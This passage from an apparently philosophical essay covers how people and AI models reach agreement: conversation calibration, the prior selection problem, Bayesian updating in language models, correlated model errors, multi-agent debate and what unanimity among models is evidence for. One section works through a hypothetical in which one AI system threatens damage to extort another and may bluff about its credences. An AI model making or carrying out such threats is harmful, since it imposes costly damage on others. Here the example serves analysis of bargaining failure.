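3. The model revises its prediction to 0.7. It doesn't know what the doctor noticed, but it can use the record of earlier days on which the doctor gave a similar reply.
4. They go on until two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Then they find out whether the patient had an infection, and the next day they discuss another patient.

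Each party must satisfy a condition called *conversation calibration*. Among all patients for whom the doctor predicted 0.8 in the second round and the model predicted 0.7 in the third, 70 per cent must turn out to have an infection. The infection rate must also match the model's prediction for every other pair of numbers and in every round in which the model makes a prediction, and the doctor must meet a matching condition. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy conversation calibration automatically. But it demands much less than Bayesian reasoning, because it considers only the last two predictions, not the whole conversation.

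If both parties are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough series of days they will agree within

> 1/(ε²δ)

rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, and the proof is similar. Suppose the doctor says 0.8, the model replies 0.7, and 70 per cent of such patients have an infection. The average squared errors are:

> Doctor: 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22
>
> Model: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

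The error falls by 0.01, the square of the gap between 0.8 and 0.7. So when the parties disagree by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days, the average error falls by more than δε² each round, which limits how long the disagreement can last. Conversation therefore also makes the predictions more accurate, and longer conversations improve them more.

Under this bound, the doctor and the model might need 1,000 rounds to agree within 0.1 on 90 per cent of days, which is impractical, though most conversations could be much shorter. Collina and colleagues prove a smaller bound of 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds in this case, for parties who exchange only recommended actions, such as "order a scan". The tolerance then applies to how much worse each party thinks the other's recommendation is than its own.

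Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to convert any predictive model into one that is approximately calibrated in conversation, whoever the other party is. Nothing similar guarantees that the doctor will be calibrated. A hospital could check the doctor's record, but it would need data from many days for each pair of predictions.

In this setting, Ana and Ben don't need a common prior because they can learn from outcomes. They could begin with very different opinions about infections, and both would correct those opinions as they saw what happened to the patients. The method therefore can't help with a question that arises only once or whose answer nobody will ever learn.

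Like ideal Bayesians, calibrated parties can agree without pooling what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) uses a stronger condition that aims to make agreement combine the parties' information. Roughly, after any pair of predictions, neither party could have done noticeably better by following another rule from a fixed list. If the list includes every rule that always predicts the same number, this condition implies conversation calibration. But it doesn't help in the example of the two fair coins that may match, because no rule based on one coin can beat a prediction of 1/2. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) draws on both papers and on research into why groups of language models fail at shared tasks.

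### A threat that only one side finds credible

A long record of outcomes doesn't help two AI systems that meet in a single high-stakes negotiation. The researcher Jesse Clifton has pointed out that developers working separately may give their systems different but reasonable priors, and that the systems may then fail to reach bargains that would benefit both. He calls this the *prior selection problem*. It is especially serious for beliefs about what the other side keeps private, such as whether it is bluffing, because there is little evidence about such things.

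Suppose system A demands 20 units from system B and threatens to do damage that would cost B 100 units and A itself 10. Some systems can bind themselves to carry out a threat and others can't, and B doesn't know which kind A is. If B has credence *p* that the threat is binding, refusing has an expected cost of 100*p*, so B will pay only if *p* is greater than 0.2. A can in fact bind itself, but it will do so only if it expects B to pay. A has to estimate how likely B thinks it is that the threat is binding, and it assumes that B has the same prior as A does:

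| A's estimate of B's credence | B's actual credence | What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | A makes the threat and B pays | +20 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | A makes the threat, B refuses and A carries it out | −10 | −100 |

When the credences differ, both systems do worse than if they had shared either prior. Neither has miscalculated, and both priors may be reasonable given how little evidence there is. But the disaster also depends on A not knowing B's prior. If A had known that B's credence was 0.1, it would have made no threat. A can't easily find this out by asking, because B has a reason to say it doesn't believe threats even if it does.

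Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their systems will form credences in such cases. The systems might use the number that best fits a record both can see. If 3 of 20 comparable threats had proved binding, the number with the smallest squared error would be 0.15, and A would make no threat. This requires much less cooperation than building one system together. Still, the developers' interests conflict, since B's developer would prefer a method that gives low numbers.

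A credence chosen this way is also a convention, which a system would use in the negotiation even if its own prior gave a different one. The two systems would need no convention if both had the single rational prior that Uniqueness requires and this were common knowledge between them, but no developer knows how to supply that prior.

### Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

Collina and colleagues mention earlier work that analysed conversations between language models on the assumption that the models are Bayesians with a shared prior. In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models update like Bayesians. The models had to recommend flights to a user over several rounds, working out the user's preferences from earlier choices. Their recommendations improved less with more information than Bayes' rule would require. Training the models to imitate the predictions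 of a Bayesian program improved their performance, and the improvement carried over to other tasks.

Language models therefore don't have to fail in this way. The models in this experiment are also old, so current ones may be closer to the Bayesian standard or further from it. But a theorem about ideal Bayesians doesn't apply to a language model just because the model can output a probability.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

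Different models might agree because each has learned what the world is like. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Later research has found that models' mistakes also become more similar, which wouldn't be explained just by their approaching a correct model of reality.

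*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. Accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so the main measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the figure was 60 per cent. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would choose the same one a third of the time.

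Errors overlapped more between models that came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may choose those more often. The greater overlap between accurate models therefore might not mean that they share the same weaknesses. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses one model to grade another's work will tend to miss the mistakes that both make.

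*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models are also strikingly similar in open-ended writing, where there is no correct answer. Its best-known example is that models' responses to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They analysed them in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and the results contradicted the two-cluster claim.

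Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to one question will probably have more in common than answers to two different questions. This accounted for much of the measured similarity, but some remained under a stricter comparison. Changing the prompt also reliably made the responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Even if it is, models that favour the same metaphors may still have different credences about matters of fact.

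### Whether exchanging answers leads to the truth

In *multi-agent debate*, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A person or another model may then judge the result. Collina and colleagues note that these debates resemble their protocols and suggest that enforcing calibration could improve the debates. Without calibration, a model that changes its answer is not guaranteed to become more accurate, and it may abandon a correct answer for another model's confident but wrong one.

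In 2025, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and debate across seven benchmarks and found that most of the gain usually credited to debate came from taking a majority vote. In their mathematical model of debate, the agents' average belief in the correct answer is expected to stay the same from one round to the next, so the agents can come to agree without getting closer to the truth on average. A majority vote can still help because it cancels out some independent errors, but it can't cancel out an error that most voters share.

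Two models that communicate well with each other may communicate less well with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), one member of each pair described images to the other over repeated turns. Pairs of people and pairs of models both became accurate and developed shared ways of describing the images. Mixed pairs were less accurate and shared less vocabulary. A new prompt led the models to shorten their descriptions much as people do, but mixed pairs still did worse. This may be because models describing images to a person didn't adjust to whether their earlier descriptions had worked. The experiment tested conventions, not credences, but exchanging credences also depends on each party understanding the other's messages.

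### What agreement between models is evidence for

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and all three answer yes to a question on which Ana's credence in yes starts at 0.5. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is yes are 9³, or 729, to 1, and her credence should be 0.999. If they always follow the same source, like the three programs that read one alarm, her credence should be 0.9.

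Models with overlapping training probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they all follow one source on half of the questions and err independently on the rest. The odds are then

> (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³) ≈ 16 to 1,

so Ana's credence should be about 0.94. If twenty such models all answer yes, her credence should be only about 0.91, which is lower than it was with three. Twenty independent models would rarely be unanimous, so their unanimity suggests that they are following the common source. A shared mistake in the training text could play the part of that source.

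Agreement between models with overlapping training is not evidence that rational agents must agree. Training gives a model something like a prior and a body of evidence, so these models share much of both. Permissivists and defenders of Uniqueness both expect agents with similar priors and similar evidence to reach similar conclusions, so the agreement is equally likely on either view.

A more informative experiment would give models the same data but very different priors, then check whether they agreed on questions the data don't settle. If they disagreed, a defender of Uniqueness could reply that at least one of them had reasoned badly, while a permissivist could explain agreement by saying that the developers had not made the priors different enough.
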